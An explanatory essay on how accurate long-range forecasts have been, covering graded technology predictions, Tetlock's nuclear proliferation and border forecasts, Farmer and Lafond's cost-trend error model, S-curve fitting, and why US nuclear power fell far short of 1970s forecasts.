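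Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a similar pattern in military technology. They collected forecasts for about 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They left out forecasts that were too vague to assess or that concerned naval, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and reduced the rest to 81 short statements. Ten senior Army scientists used public sources to judge the statements in their own fields, with four to ten of them judging each statement.

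Their average score was 0.76 out of 1. The 38 statements about information, such as those on sensors, command systems and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87. The 43 about physical things, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the two groups were equally predictable. Kott and Perconti give a p-value of 0.0044 if a half-true statement counts as correct, and 0.035 if it counts as incorrect.

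Part of the gap arises because the list includes forecasts that contradict each other. The lowest score, 0.50, was for weapons that fire at targets in direct view. This category has only nine statements, and four of them form two contradictory pairs. For example, one writer expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another expected no such guns on ground or air platforms. At most one statement in each pair can be entirely true, so the highest score the category could reach was about 0.78.

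The wording of the forecasts may also favour computing. "Pervasive business use of computers" leaves open how many businesses would use them and for what. A forecast of human hibernation for "months to years" is much easier to judge a failure. Albright's explanation is that forecasters in 1967 could extend long-running trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing and communications. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain the difference from their data.

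If Albright is right that computing was predictable because a trend lasted, forecasters who relied on the trend should have done badly once it weakened. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded a group of well-known futurists, thinks they did. He recalls that by around 2000, undergraduates were learning that gains in processor speed would soon be hard to sustain. Many futurists still assumed that computers would keep improving at the same rate or faster.

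Luu also describes forecasters applying the pattern of computing to other fields. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the yearly gains were roughly steady or shrinking.

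### How generous is the judge?

Assessments of Kurzweil's predictions differ widely. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, credited him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and including another 12 that were off by only a year or two. Luu graded the list Diamandis had cited and found 7% correct.

A dispute between Luu and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, shows how such gaps arise. Karnofsky relied on two gradings of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999, one for 2009 and one for 2019. The graders sorted the predictions into true, weakly true, undecided, weakly false and false. Karnofsky counted "weakly true" with "true" and called the record between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu argues that a weakly true prediction is false as written.

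The better choice depends on the purpose. A company deciding what to research may benefit from a forecast that was roughly right. Someone checking whether a forecaster's 90% predictions come true 90% of the time needs a fixed rule, and it is fairest to choose that rule before seeing the results.

Karnofsky also commissioned a new grading from Arb Research, a small firm. He wanted forecasters who had thought seriously about technologies somewhat like AI but were not famous for having been right. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he says he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are called the "Big Three" of science fiction and are famous for their stories. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky thought this was fine, although he had no clear benchmark.

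Luu took his names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he also avoided choosing people because they had been right. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy score of 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others' predictions were too vague, too few or too distant to score. Luu thinks the futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas to subjects they knew little about, and that people with deep knowledge of a field did better. But he admits that he chose the second group from memory, so he may have remembered them because they were right. The only perfect score went to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bet against other people's bold predictions, so Luu's percentages partly measure how bold each person was.

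Forecasters who grade themselves have a reason to be generous. Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, assessed 107 forecasts for 2025 from a 1997 book he wrote with Joseph Coates and John Mahaffie. With sixteen years to go, he rated 66% "on track", 22% as needing "a boost", and the rest as coming soon or already happening. None of these grades means a forecast is wrong. Fellow futurists he asked to score the list gave it an average of 3.42 out of 5, compared with his own 4.05.

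Hines graded some unlikely forecasts generously. One was that people in advanced countries would use a third less energy by 2025 than in 1990. He wrote that this would not happen on present trends, but rated it "on track" because attitudes seemed to be changing. He gave the same grade to forecasts of a global currency, deserts watered with Antarctic icebergs, and a nuclear disaster worse than Chernobyl. None of these had happened by the end of 2025.

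Some of the other forecasts on the list did well, so a few bad examples don't show how accurate the whole list was. The list included a worldwide broadband network and widespread computer literacy, both of which were already arriving in 2009. It also included a population of 8.4 billion by 2025. Hines marked that forecast down because population growth was slowing, but the actual figure was about 8.2 billion, so the forecast was about 2% too high. Hines wrote that a more accurate assessment would have to wait until 2025.

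### Why the headline rates differ

The table sets the results side by side. The percentages measure different things, so they cannot rank the forecasters.

| Study | Forecasts | Judges | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | 8 experts | Average rating at or above "came true" | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts, short and long | The researchers | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% for eleven years or more |
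| Mullins | 435 forecasts in six fields | The researchers | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, from the 1990s for about 2020 | 10 Army scientists | System ready, on sale or in trial use, with partial credit | 76% |
| Hines | 107 forecasts for 2025, graded in 2009 | One of the forecasters | "On track" | 66% |
| Karnofsky | Predictions by three science-fiction writers | Arb Research | Prediction came true | About 35% to 50% |
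| Luu | Predictions by well-known futurists | Luu | Prediction true as written | 3% to 10% for those with enough to score |

Among the formal studies, Kott and Perconti found the highest accuracy, 76%, and Fye and colleagues found the lowest, 14%. A military system could pass Kott and Perconti's test if engineers in any technologically developed country had built it and qualified it through tests at any time before the deadline, even if no army had adopted it. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen near a particular year, so a technology that arrived much too early failed.

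Kott and Perconti's result also depends on how they count. The average score is 76%. The figure rises to 81% if every statement that was at least half true counts as correct. It reaches 89% if a forecast counts as correct whenever it pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active. On that last measure, a forecast that a weapon would exist by 2020 could be correct even if nobody had built it.

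Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of subjects. Information technologies made up nearly half of Kott and Perconti's list. If they had made up a tenth, with the same average score in each group, the overall score would have been 67%. Mullins's sample includes many forecasts about the economy, which were much less accurate than those about technology. But more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, so Mullins could not tell whether the subject or the method explained their lower accuracy.

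Scoring only clear forecasts may raise or lower the measured accuracy, because it excludes both vague forecasts that a lenient judge would have marked correct and confused ones that were unlikely to come true. Wording remained a problem even after this selection. Mullins's team needed moderate or heavy interpretation to check 41% of the forecasts they verified, and Hines's main advice to other forecasters was to define words such as "widespread" and "routine".

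Most of these studies do not compare their results with chance, but Kott and Perconti mention a 1981 exercise that allows such a comparison. The forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about one time in twenty. The same calculation is impossible for the 76%, because nobody recorded how many of the 81 statements an ordinary officer in the 1990s would have thought obvious.

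All these studies also start from what people predicted, so they miss the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the more profound limitation of their work. An army can suffer as much from failing to foresee an enemy's new weapon as from preparing for one that never arrives, but only the second mistake lowers the accuracy score.

### What happens to a forecast's conditions

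Mullins's team dealt with conditions in the opposite way to Kott and Perconti. The team excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen", on the ground that nobody can verify them. Showing that X caused Y is much harder than showing that Y happened, but the rule also removes some of the few forecasts in which the forecaster stated what the outcome depended on.

Kott and Perconti kept conditional forecasts but removed the conditions. If a forecaster had written that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in some line of research, they recorded a prediction that it would be available by 2020. One of the forecasters, Michael O'Hanlon, had discussed the uncertainties at length, and Kott and Perconti concede that they had to ignore that discussion. For that reason they declined to compare forecasters with one another.

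Suppose a forecaster predicts that each of ten technologies will arrive by a given date if its funding continues. Governments cancel the funding for four of them, which fail, and the other six arrive on time. Under Kott and Perconti's approach, the forecaster is right 60% of the time. If Mullins's team treated the forecasts as causal claims, the forecaster would have no score. Scoring only the cases where the funding continued would give six out of six.

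Kott and Perconti tried to keep one kind of outside influence out of the score by judging whether a system was ready, not whether armies used it, because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment. In their view, technical progress and political events "deserve to be forecasted separately". Looking for the technology in any developed country also helps, since one government's decision to cancel a project would not affect the score if another country finished it. But if a treaty or a budget cut stopped the work everywhere before the system was ready, the forecast would still count as an ordinary miss.

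Albright's ratings mix the two kinds of failure. The four worst forecasts include human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining. Nobody in 2000 knew how to put a person into hibernation for months. Nuclear explosives had existed since 1945, but using them for mining depended on cost and permission as well as engineering.

Mullins's team kept detailed notes but had no separate field for the cause of a failure. Some of the forecasts they checked were about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which had broken up by then. The team treated this as a difficulty of interpretation. They also noted that a 1990 United Nations outlook assumed that economic imbalances would gradually shrink. The scoring rules would treat a failed forecast from that outlook the same way whether or not the assumption held.

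In 1975, NASA forecast that the US space programme could develop reusable, vertical-landing heavy rockets for cheap transport to orbit by 2000. The team noted that the only reusable launcher in 1988 was the Space Shuttle, which was only partly reusable. By 2018 a reusable heavy rocket that landed vertically existed, but it was not yet as cheap as NASA had forecast. The team recorded a failure and rated the forecast "somewhat realized". They didn't record whether engineering problems or a lack of money caused the delay.

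## How fast does accuracy fall as the date moves further away?

A success rate for forecasts of "ten years or more" combines ten-year forecasts with forecasts of thirty years or more. To isolate the effect of distance, a researcher can ask the same people the same question for several deadlines and wait for every deadline to pass. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports a rare case of this. The questions came from a side project of Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment study and concerned countries rather than technology.

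### The same question at 5, 10 and 25 years

In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list and also estimated the chance that secession, force or negotiation would change particular borders. Four members of the first group and eleven of the second counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because they had worked on it or written about it. Nine of the second group counted as experts on borders.

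Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions that were neither impossible to answer, such as who would be US president in 25 years, nor obvious, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. They chose subjects that change slowly and left out countries where change was hard to imagine. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change within 25 years, including those about Russia's borders with Georgia and Ukraine.

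The table compares average Brier scores, where lower is better, with two baselines. "No change" gives every event a probability of zero. "Base rate" gives every event a probability equal to the share of events that happened by the deadline, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
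| Proliferation: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.057 |
| Proliferation: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.097 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

At 25 years, the proliferation experts' error was half that of the base-rate forecast. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear in that time and 9% to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no detectable difference in forecasts about borders.

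Error grew by about 0.002 a year on proliferation and 0.005 a year on borders. The second rate is roughly 2.5 times the first, but that ratio is imprecise because each rate has a standard error of 0.001. Some of the growth would have occurred for any forecaster, because more borders change in 25 years than in 5, and even the base-rate forecast scores worse as events become less rare. Between 5 and 25 years, the base-rate forecast's error grew by about 0.08 on both subjects. The border forecasters' error grew by 0.09, so they kept most of their small lead over the base-rate forecast. The proliferation experts' error grew by only 0.03, so their lead widened.

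Another measure, the *area under the curve*, is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, across all such pairs, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on how common the events are, and guessing gives 0.5. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentaries on their study, reports that the proliferation experts' score barely fell, from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25. The other forecasters' score fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Accuracy on borders fell further, from 0.86 to 0.75.

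### If Iran had built the bomb

To test how much these scores depend on how history turned out, Tetlock and his coauthors changed some outcomes and scored the forecasts again. They first informally asked colleagues which alternative histories of nuclear weapons since 1997 were plausible. Only one, a nuclear-armed Iran, reached the level they called moderately plausible.

Rescoring Iran as a nuclear power from 2008 slightly widened the experts' lead. As a standardised effect size, which divides the average gap between the groups by its spread across questions, the lead rose from 0.40 to 0.43. The arithmetic explains why. If a forecaster gave an event probability p, changing the outcome from "no" to "yes" changes the Brier score by:

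(1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p

The experts' lead on that question therefore changes by twice the difference between their average probability and the other forecasters'. Over 25 years, the experts gave Iran an average of 52% and the others gave it 46%, so the experts' lead rises by 0.12. The experts gave Iraq 37% and the others gave it 49%, so a nuclear-armed Iraq would have lowered the experts' lead by 0.24.

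Tetlock and colleagues also tried a scenario in which a Middle Eastern arms race left Iran, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Libya with nuclear weapons. Everyone's scores became much worse, and the experts' lead narrowed to 0.36. In their later reply, however, Tetlock and colleagues wrote that the lead would "vanish fast" if a nuclear Iran set off a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond.

Both statements can be right, depending on how far the weapons spread. The average forecasts in the reply imply that the experts led the other forecasters by about 0.033 per country at 25 years. Rescoring the four Middle Eastern states cuts that lead to about 0.018, assuming that forecasts for Libya were typical of the twelve less prominent places that the reply groups together. Rescoring Egypt, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as well reduces it to roughly zero, because the experts had given all four lower probabilities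 than the other forecasters had.

The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the experts gave a 5% chance within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. The next table shows their average Brier scores over the two deadlines, for the real history and two imagined ones.

| History | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
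| No nuclear war by 2022 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

If there had been a nuclear war, the experts would have gone from leading to trailing, and an early war would have hurt their scores most. Whoever gives a rare disaster the lowest probability scores best until it happens. The absence of a war does not show who was right about the risk, because even at a risk of 5% a year, there is more than a one-in-four chance of going 25 years without one.

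Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such events because it heavily penalizes forecasters for dismissing something that then happens. If a war breaks out, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.81, and one who gave it 1% gets 0.98, which is not much worse. Both scoring rules are proper, but under the logarithmic score the second forecaster's penalty is double the first's, at 4.6 compared with 2.3.

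The war test changes the answer to one question and keeps all other outcomes as they happened. A real nuclear war would probably also have moved borders and altered other countries' weapons programmes, so many forecasts could have failed together. By contrast, separately rescoring the forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded raised the border forecasters' error only slightly.

### Skill, or a quiet quarter-century?

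Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study had few forecasters, a crude measure of expertise, and what they call "easy questions in a placid period of history". The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to choose between 0% and 10%. About 65% of the answers were zero.

The statistical evidence for the experts' lead is also weaker than it looks. The significance test treats 126 combinations of place, year and horizon as separate cases, but they concern only 23 places, and only three of those went nuclear. A sceptic could say that the experts' general outlook happened to suit the period. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the lead remains when they count only the hard cases, whether they limit these to the three countries that went nuclear or add Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. This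 answers the objection that the experts gained only by ruling out easy cases such as Brazil and Sweden, but three events are still very few.

Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy at every horizon, and it helped most at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement between forecasters that far ahead is random error, which averaging cancels out. But averaging cannot remove errors that all the forecasters share, such as treating an unlikely war as impossible.

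The commentators offered reasons why nuclear proliferation was easier to forecast than border changes. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the political scientist Daniel Treisman argued that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everybody can see them. A bomb programme needs known materials and skills, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Treisman also suggested that the effect of economic development on democracy may be easier to forecast over a long period than a short one.

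Etel Solingen, another commentator, suggested that the non-experts had expected threatened states to build bombs if they could, and had overlooked domestic politics and sanctions. The averages mostly fit her explanation. Eight states had not built bombs even though this reasoning would make them likely to, and the non-experts gave higher average probabilities than the experts did for six of them.

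In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast questions whether researchers should score yes-or-no forecasts at all, since a good theory predicts what will happen under particular conditions. His example is John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war. Mearsheimer assumed in his first footnote that NATO would dissolve, but it expanded instead. Poast goes too far in concluding that the forecast was "actually quite accurate". A peaceful western Europe inside NATO supports Mearsheimer only if he also claimed that NATO would keep the peace, and his forecast about a Europe without NATO remains untested.

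Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the errors at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended them to a century. On these curves, the proliferation experts would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after 100 years, while the border forecasters would stop beating it after a little over 50 years. This is weak evidence, because each curve relies on only three horizons and a constant 50% is a poor forecast for events that rarely happen.

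### Do technology forecasts get worse after ten years?

The two largest studies of past technology forecasts seem to disagree about whether accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, quotes their conclusion that "long-term forecasts have a worse success rate than a random guess". Mullins, whose sample also covered subjects other than technology, found nearly the same success rate at every horizon.

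A constant success rate can still hide a decline, because Mullins's 30% rule let a thirty-year forecast miss by nine years but a ten-year forecast by only three. The formula for a random guess used earlier, (1 + 0.6t)/59, shows how much easier the test becomes:

| Horizon | Successes | Success rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 17% |
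| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 31% |

The last two guess rates assume that horizons were evenly spread within each group, up to 36 years. On that assumption, the forecasters' advantage over guessing fell from 22 percentage points to about 5, so the widening tolerance could explain why Mullins found no decline. Removing twelve outliers, as Mullins did for the main analysis, raises the bottom success rate to 37% and hardly affects the comparison.

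However, Mullins found that among the events that had happened, the errors in years showed no tendency to grow with the horizon. If that held for all the forecasts, the success rate within a fixed tolerance would also be constant across horizons. But the study is from 2018, so it includes only delays that had ended by then. Of two forecasts made in 1970, one for 1980 could be recorded as up to 38 years late, but one for 2000 could be recorded as at most 18 years late. The largest errors in the longest-range forecasts may therefore be missing from the data.

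Both studies used the widening tolerance, however, so it cannot explain why they disagree. The decline that Fye and colleagues found is more striking because their longer forecasts had wider windows. The studies disagree partly because Fye and colleagues compared long forecasts with short ones, while Mullins's sample had no short ones. Both findings would be correct if accuracy fell during the first decade and then levelled off.

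That still leaves a large difference at similar horizons. For forecasts of 11 to 20 years, the success rate was 14% in Fye and colleagues' sample and 33% in Mullins's. The choice of documents may explain the difference. Among Mullins's documents with at least ten checked forecasts, success rates ranged from 18% to 68%, so a different selection could have given a much lower average. Scoring both samples with the same fixed tolerance, such as three years at every horizon, would better test how accuracy changes with distance. Mullins varied the tolerance from zero to 100% of the horizon, but reported the results by method, not by horizon.

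Accuracy can also fall towards chance without reaching it. In 2015 Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of experts in his earlier research had "declined toward chance five years out". Tarsney, following Muehlhauser, points out that their accuracy was still significantly better than chance.

### How a cost trend loses precision

A forecaster who uses a trend can calculate the likely error at each horizon in advance, then check the calculation against history. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies. They started from a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost changes by a roughly constant percentage each year.

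Real costs wander around such a trend, and the long-range error depends on how they wander. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treats each year's departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond used a *random walk with drift*, in which departures last:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. If a shortage raises the cost by 20% this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost. In the fitted-line model, next year's forecast would return to the old line.

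To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond add τ times the estimated drift to today's value. Suppose the estimate, μ̂, is the average yearly change over the past m years. The forecast error is then:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

If the shocks are independent, the sum of τ of them has a variance of τK². The estimated drift is off by the average of m past shocks, which has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying that mistake by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two parts add up:

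variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

At short horizons the first term is larger, and the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon. When the horizon is longer than the record of past data, the second term is larger, and the error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. Many of Farmer and Lafond's series had only 15 or 20 data points, so much of the error in a forecast several decades ahead comes from not knowing the trend.

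Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after falling about 10% a year since 1980, according to Farmer and Lafond. The ranges below assume a drift of −0.10 and, for illustration, a yearly shock of K = 0.15, which means the cost typically ends a year about 15% above or below where the trend would have put it. They should contain the true cost 90% of the time if the model and these values are right.

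| | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost per watt | $0.30 | $0.11 |
| 90% range, from 33 years of data | $0.12 to $0.74 | $0.03 to $0.45 |
| 90% range, from 15 years of data | $0.11 to $0.83 | $0.02 to $0.60 |

With 33 years of data, the top of the range is about six times the bottom for a forecast 10 years ahead and about sixteen times for one 20 years ahead. If a new use for solar power becomes worthwhile at $0.30 per watt, the same model gives an 8% chance that the cost will be that low after 5 years, 50% after 10 and 88% after 20.

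Farmer and Lafond tested their method with hindcasts. They took each technology's data up to some past year, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with what followed. Errors should be larger for technologies with erratic costs, and larger at twenty years than at two, so they divided each error by the size the model predicted for it. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should follow the same distribution for every technology and horizon.

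The errors fitted this pattern well once Farmer and Lafond allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next. Carry-over makes long-range forecasts less certain because bad years tend to follow one another. In this kind of model, carry-over can at most roughly double the variance of a long-range forecast for a given amount of yearly variation, which would make the forecast range about 1.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale.

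Even so, it can greatly change a small probability. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. With the example's values, independent shocks would make that chance about 1%, while doubling the variance would make it about 6%.

The hindcasts also tested the method on trends that changed. Several of the 53 cost series contain clear breaks, which Farmer and Lafond kept in the test without modifying the model to predict them. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They present the method as a benchmark for other forecasts, including those of experts, who for several decades underestimated the cost of US nuclear power by a factor of about three.

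### When growth levels off

A cost can keep falling for decades, but the spread of a technology eventually reaches a limit. Forecasters often describe it with an S-curve, in which use grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

use at time t = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the year in which use reaches half the ceiling. At first the curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so early data contain little information about L. Suppose two technologies both start at 1 unit and initially grow at a rate of 30% a year, but one has a ceiling of 100 units and the other 200. After five years they differ by less than 2%, which ordinary noise would hide. After twenty years the first has reached 80 units and the second 134.

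Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), supervised by Farmer, Lafond and a colleague, found that standard methods of fitting S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low. The bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve. A forecaster who uses these methods on a young technology will therefore tend to predict that growth will stop sooner than it does. Wagenvoort developed a correction that simulates many histories, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall below the true ones, and adjusts the estimate from the real data accordingly.

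Wagenvoort then assembled 120 historical growth paths, some of them centuries old. The paths lacked the logistic curve's symmetry between rise and levelling-off, and an asymmetric curve predicted held-out data better. A forecasting method built on these patterns gave well-calibrated probabilities in historical tests. Wagenvoort used the errors in those tests to set how much the method widens its forecast distributions.

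For 2050, the method gives a median forecast of about 80 petawatt-hours of solar energy a year, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. (A petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours.) The median is comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today, and the top of the range is 36 times the bottom. For wind, the median is about 5 petawatt-hours and the range is 4 to 17. The uncertainty is very different over the same horizon, so the number of years ahead is a poor guide to how precise a forecast can be.

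### What the error bars cover

A hindcast measures how far past forecasts missed, whatever the reason. If wars, recessions, subsidies or new laws moved costs during the years in the data, their effects are already in the estimated shocks. A cost forecast with error bars therefore assumes that future interference will be about as frequent and severe as in the data, which is a weaker assumption than "nothing interferes".

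A rare event may be missing from the data. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 72% chance of not appearing in a 33-year record. Combining many technologies helps with troubles that affect one industry at a time, such as a shortage of a particular material, but much less with a world war or a global depression. If the records cover the same peaceful decades, such an event is missing from all of them, and 53 technologies provide little more evidence about it than one.

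Researchers' choice of data can also remove interference. A technology that a government ends after five years leaves no long record of costs. Wagenvoort kept only growth paths that covered a complete S-curve, which would exclude a technology that stopped halfway. The tests on energy technologies treat nuclear power separately, as a case of outside disruption. These choices are reasonable for studying how technologies normally spread, but the resulting probabilities apply mainly to technologies that nothing stops.

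Wide error bars may still include the result of a rare event. In the solar example, suppose a ban halts all progress for ten of the next twenty years. The median cost after twenty years would then be $0.30 per watt instead of $0.11, but still well inside the 90% range. The model gives a 12% chance of a cost at least that high, based on the ordinary variation in the data. If the ban had a 30% chance, 12% would be too low, and no one could detect the error from the cost record.

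## How have wars, laws and other outside events thrown technology forecasts off?

Measuring how far a ban or an embargo throws off a forecast takes more than cost records. Histories of particular technologies can help, because they often record who cancelled what, when, and for what stated reason. People often cite nuclear power in the United States, usually as a technology that regulators and protesters stopped.

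### The reactors that never arrived

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the country would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large reactor.) Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* gives the actual capacity in 1994 as 99 gigawatts, and it had hardly changed by 2000. The forecast was 8 to 15 times the actual capacity.

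In an earlier forecast, made in 1962, the Commission assumed that demand for electricity would keep growing at its historical rate, and that reactors would be cheap and take a growing share of the market (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002, *What Can History Teach Us?*). The forecast was partly a sales argument, because the Commission wanted to promote nuclear plants. It had some success, since such optimism led utilities to subsidise early reactors.

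Later forecasts were not always more accurate than earlier ones. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, compiled forecasts of what American nuclear capacity would be in 1980. The forecast rose from 40 gigawatts in 1962 to about 150 in 1970, then fell to 102 in 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was a little over 50 gigawatts, so the forecast made 18 years ahead was closer than the one made six years ahead.

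One explanation for the shortfall is regulation and public opposition. The best-known episode is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Federal regulators then issued no operating licences for ten months and began requiring approved evacuation plans before licensing a plant. Shortly before the accident, a poll found 53% of Americans in favour of more nuclear plants and 29% against. Afterwards opponents became a majority for the first time, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America*. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and began decades of stagnation.

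The other explanation is that reactors were becoming too expensive, and demand for electricity was slowing, well before the accident. The best evidence for it is the timing. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the US government's energy statistics agency, counted the reactors that utilities ordered and cancelled each year:

| | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
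|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 38 | 41 | 28 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancelled | 7 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 16 | 6 | 18 |

US reactor orders collapsed in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, and 52 of the 100 cancellations came before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, extend the count to 2010 and find that 40% of all cancellations preceded the accident. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?*, adds that construction costs were already rising quickly and that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The accident therefore can't have caused the collapse in orders. It may have prevented a recovery in the 1980s, and that version of Poberejsky and Gex's claim fits the dates best.

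The reasons utilities gave also point to several causes, usually more than one for each cancellation. Lower forecasts of demand contributed to 52 of the 100 cancellations, difficulty in raising money to 44, regulation to 38, and the loss of a cost advantage over other plants to 18. State authorities refused to certify six reactors. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's audit agency, lists similar causes for power plants in general and adds shortages of materials and skilled workers.

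According to the Energy Information Administration, utilities cited regulation about equally often throughout the eleven years. If regulation after the accident had been the main cause, they should have cited it much more often from 1979 onwards. The only reason they cited more often in later years was the loss of the cost advantage.

Utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel plants over the same period, which seems to support the first explanation. Slower growth in demand should have hurt both kinds of plant, so something about reactors must have made them more vulnerable, though not necessarily regulation. Reactors took longer to build, cost more, and had less predictable final costs, so they were the obvious plants to cancel when money was short. Utilities had raised 30% of their capital from outside investors in 1965, and by 1980 they needed to raise 53%.

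The two explanations are also harder to separate than their supporters suggest. The Energy Information Administration concluded that regulation alone was not enough reason to cancel a reactor, but that it could lengthen construction and raise costs until the utility ran out of money. A utility that blamed its finances may therefore have been in trouble because of a safety rule. Conversely, states sometimes refused a certificate because they thought nobody would need the electricity.

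Slower demand was itself partly the result of outside events, so attributing the shortfall to demand does not rule out interference. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 raised the cost of fuel, which raised the price of electricity and slowed the economy. California's energy commission pointed out that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so demand from air conditioning could not keep growing as before. Craig and colleagues report that this kind of analysis prompted efficiency laws, which lowered demand and led utilities to cancel power plants.

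Even Three Mile Island is hard to classify as an outside event. The accident was a failure of the technology, but the ten-month freeze on licences that followed was a decision from outside. Many of the new safety rules had both kinds of cause, since regulators wrote them after operating experience revealed problems that engineers had not foreseen.

### How much could cancellations explain?

Most of the shortfall came from reactors that utilities never ordered, which the table above leaves out. By the end of 1982, American utilities had ordered 251 reactors with a combined capacity of 246 gigawatts. If they had built every one, the country would still have been 579 gigawatts short of the low end of the Commission's forecast. That is about 80% of the full 726-gigawatt gap.

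That limits what a list of cancelled plants can prove. Even if protesters and regulators alone had caused every cancellation, the cancellations would explain only a fifth of the gap. Any larger effect must have come from discouraging new orders, and utilities did not have to file their reasons for not ordering a reactor.

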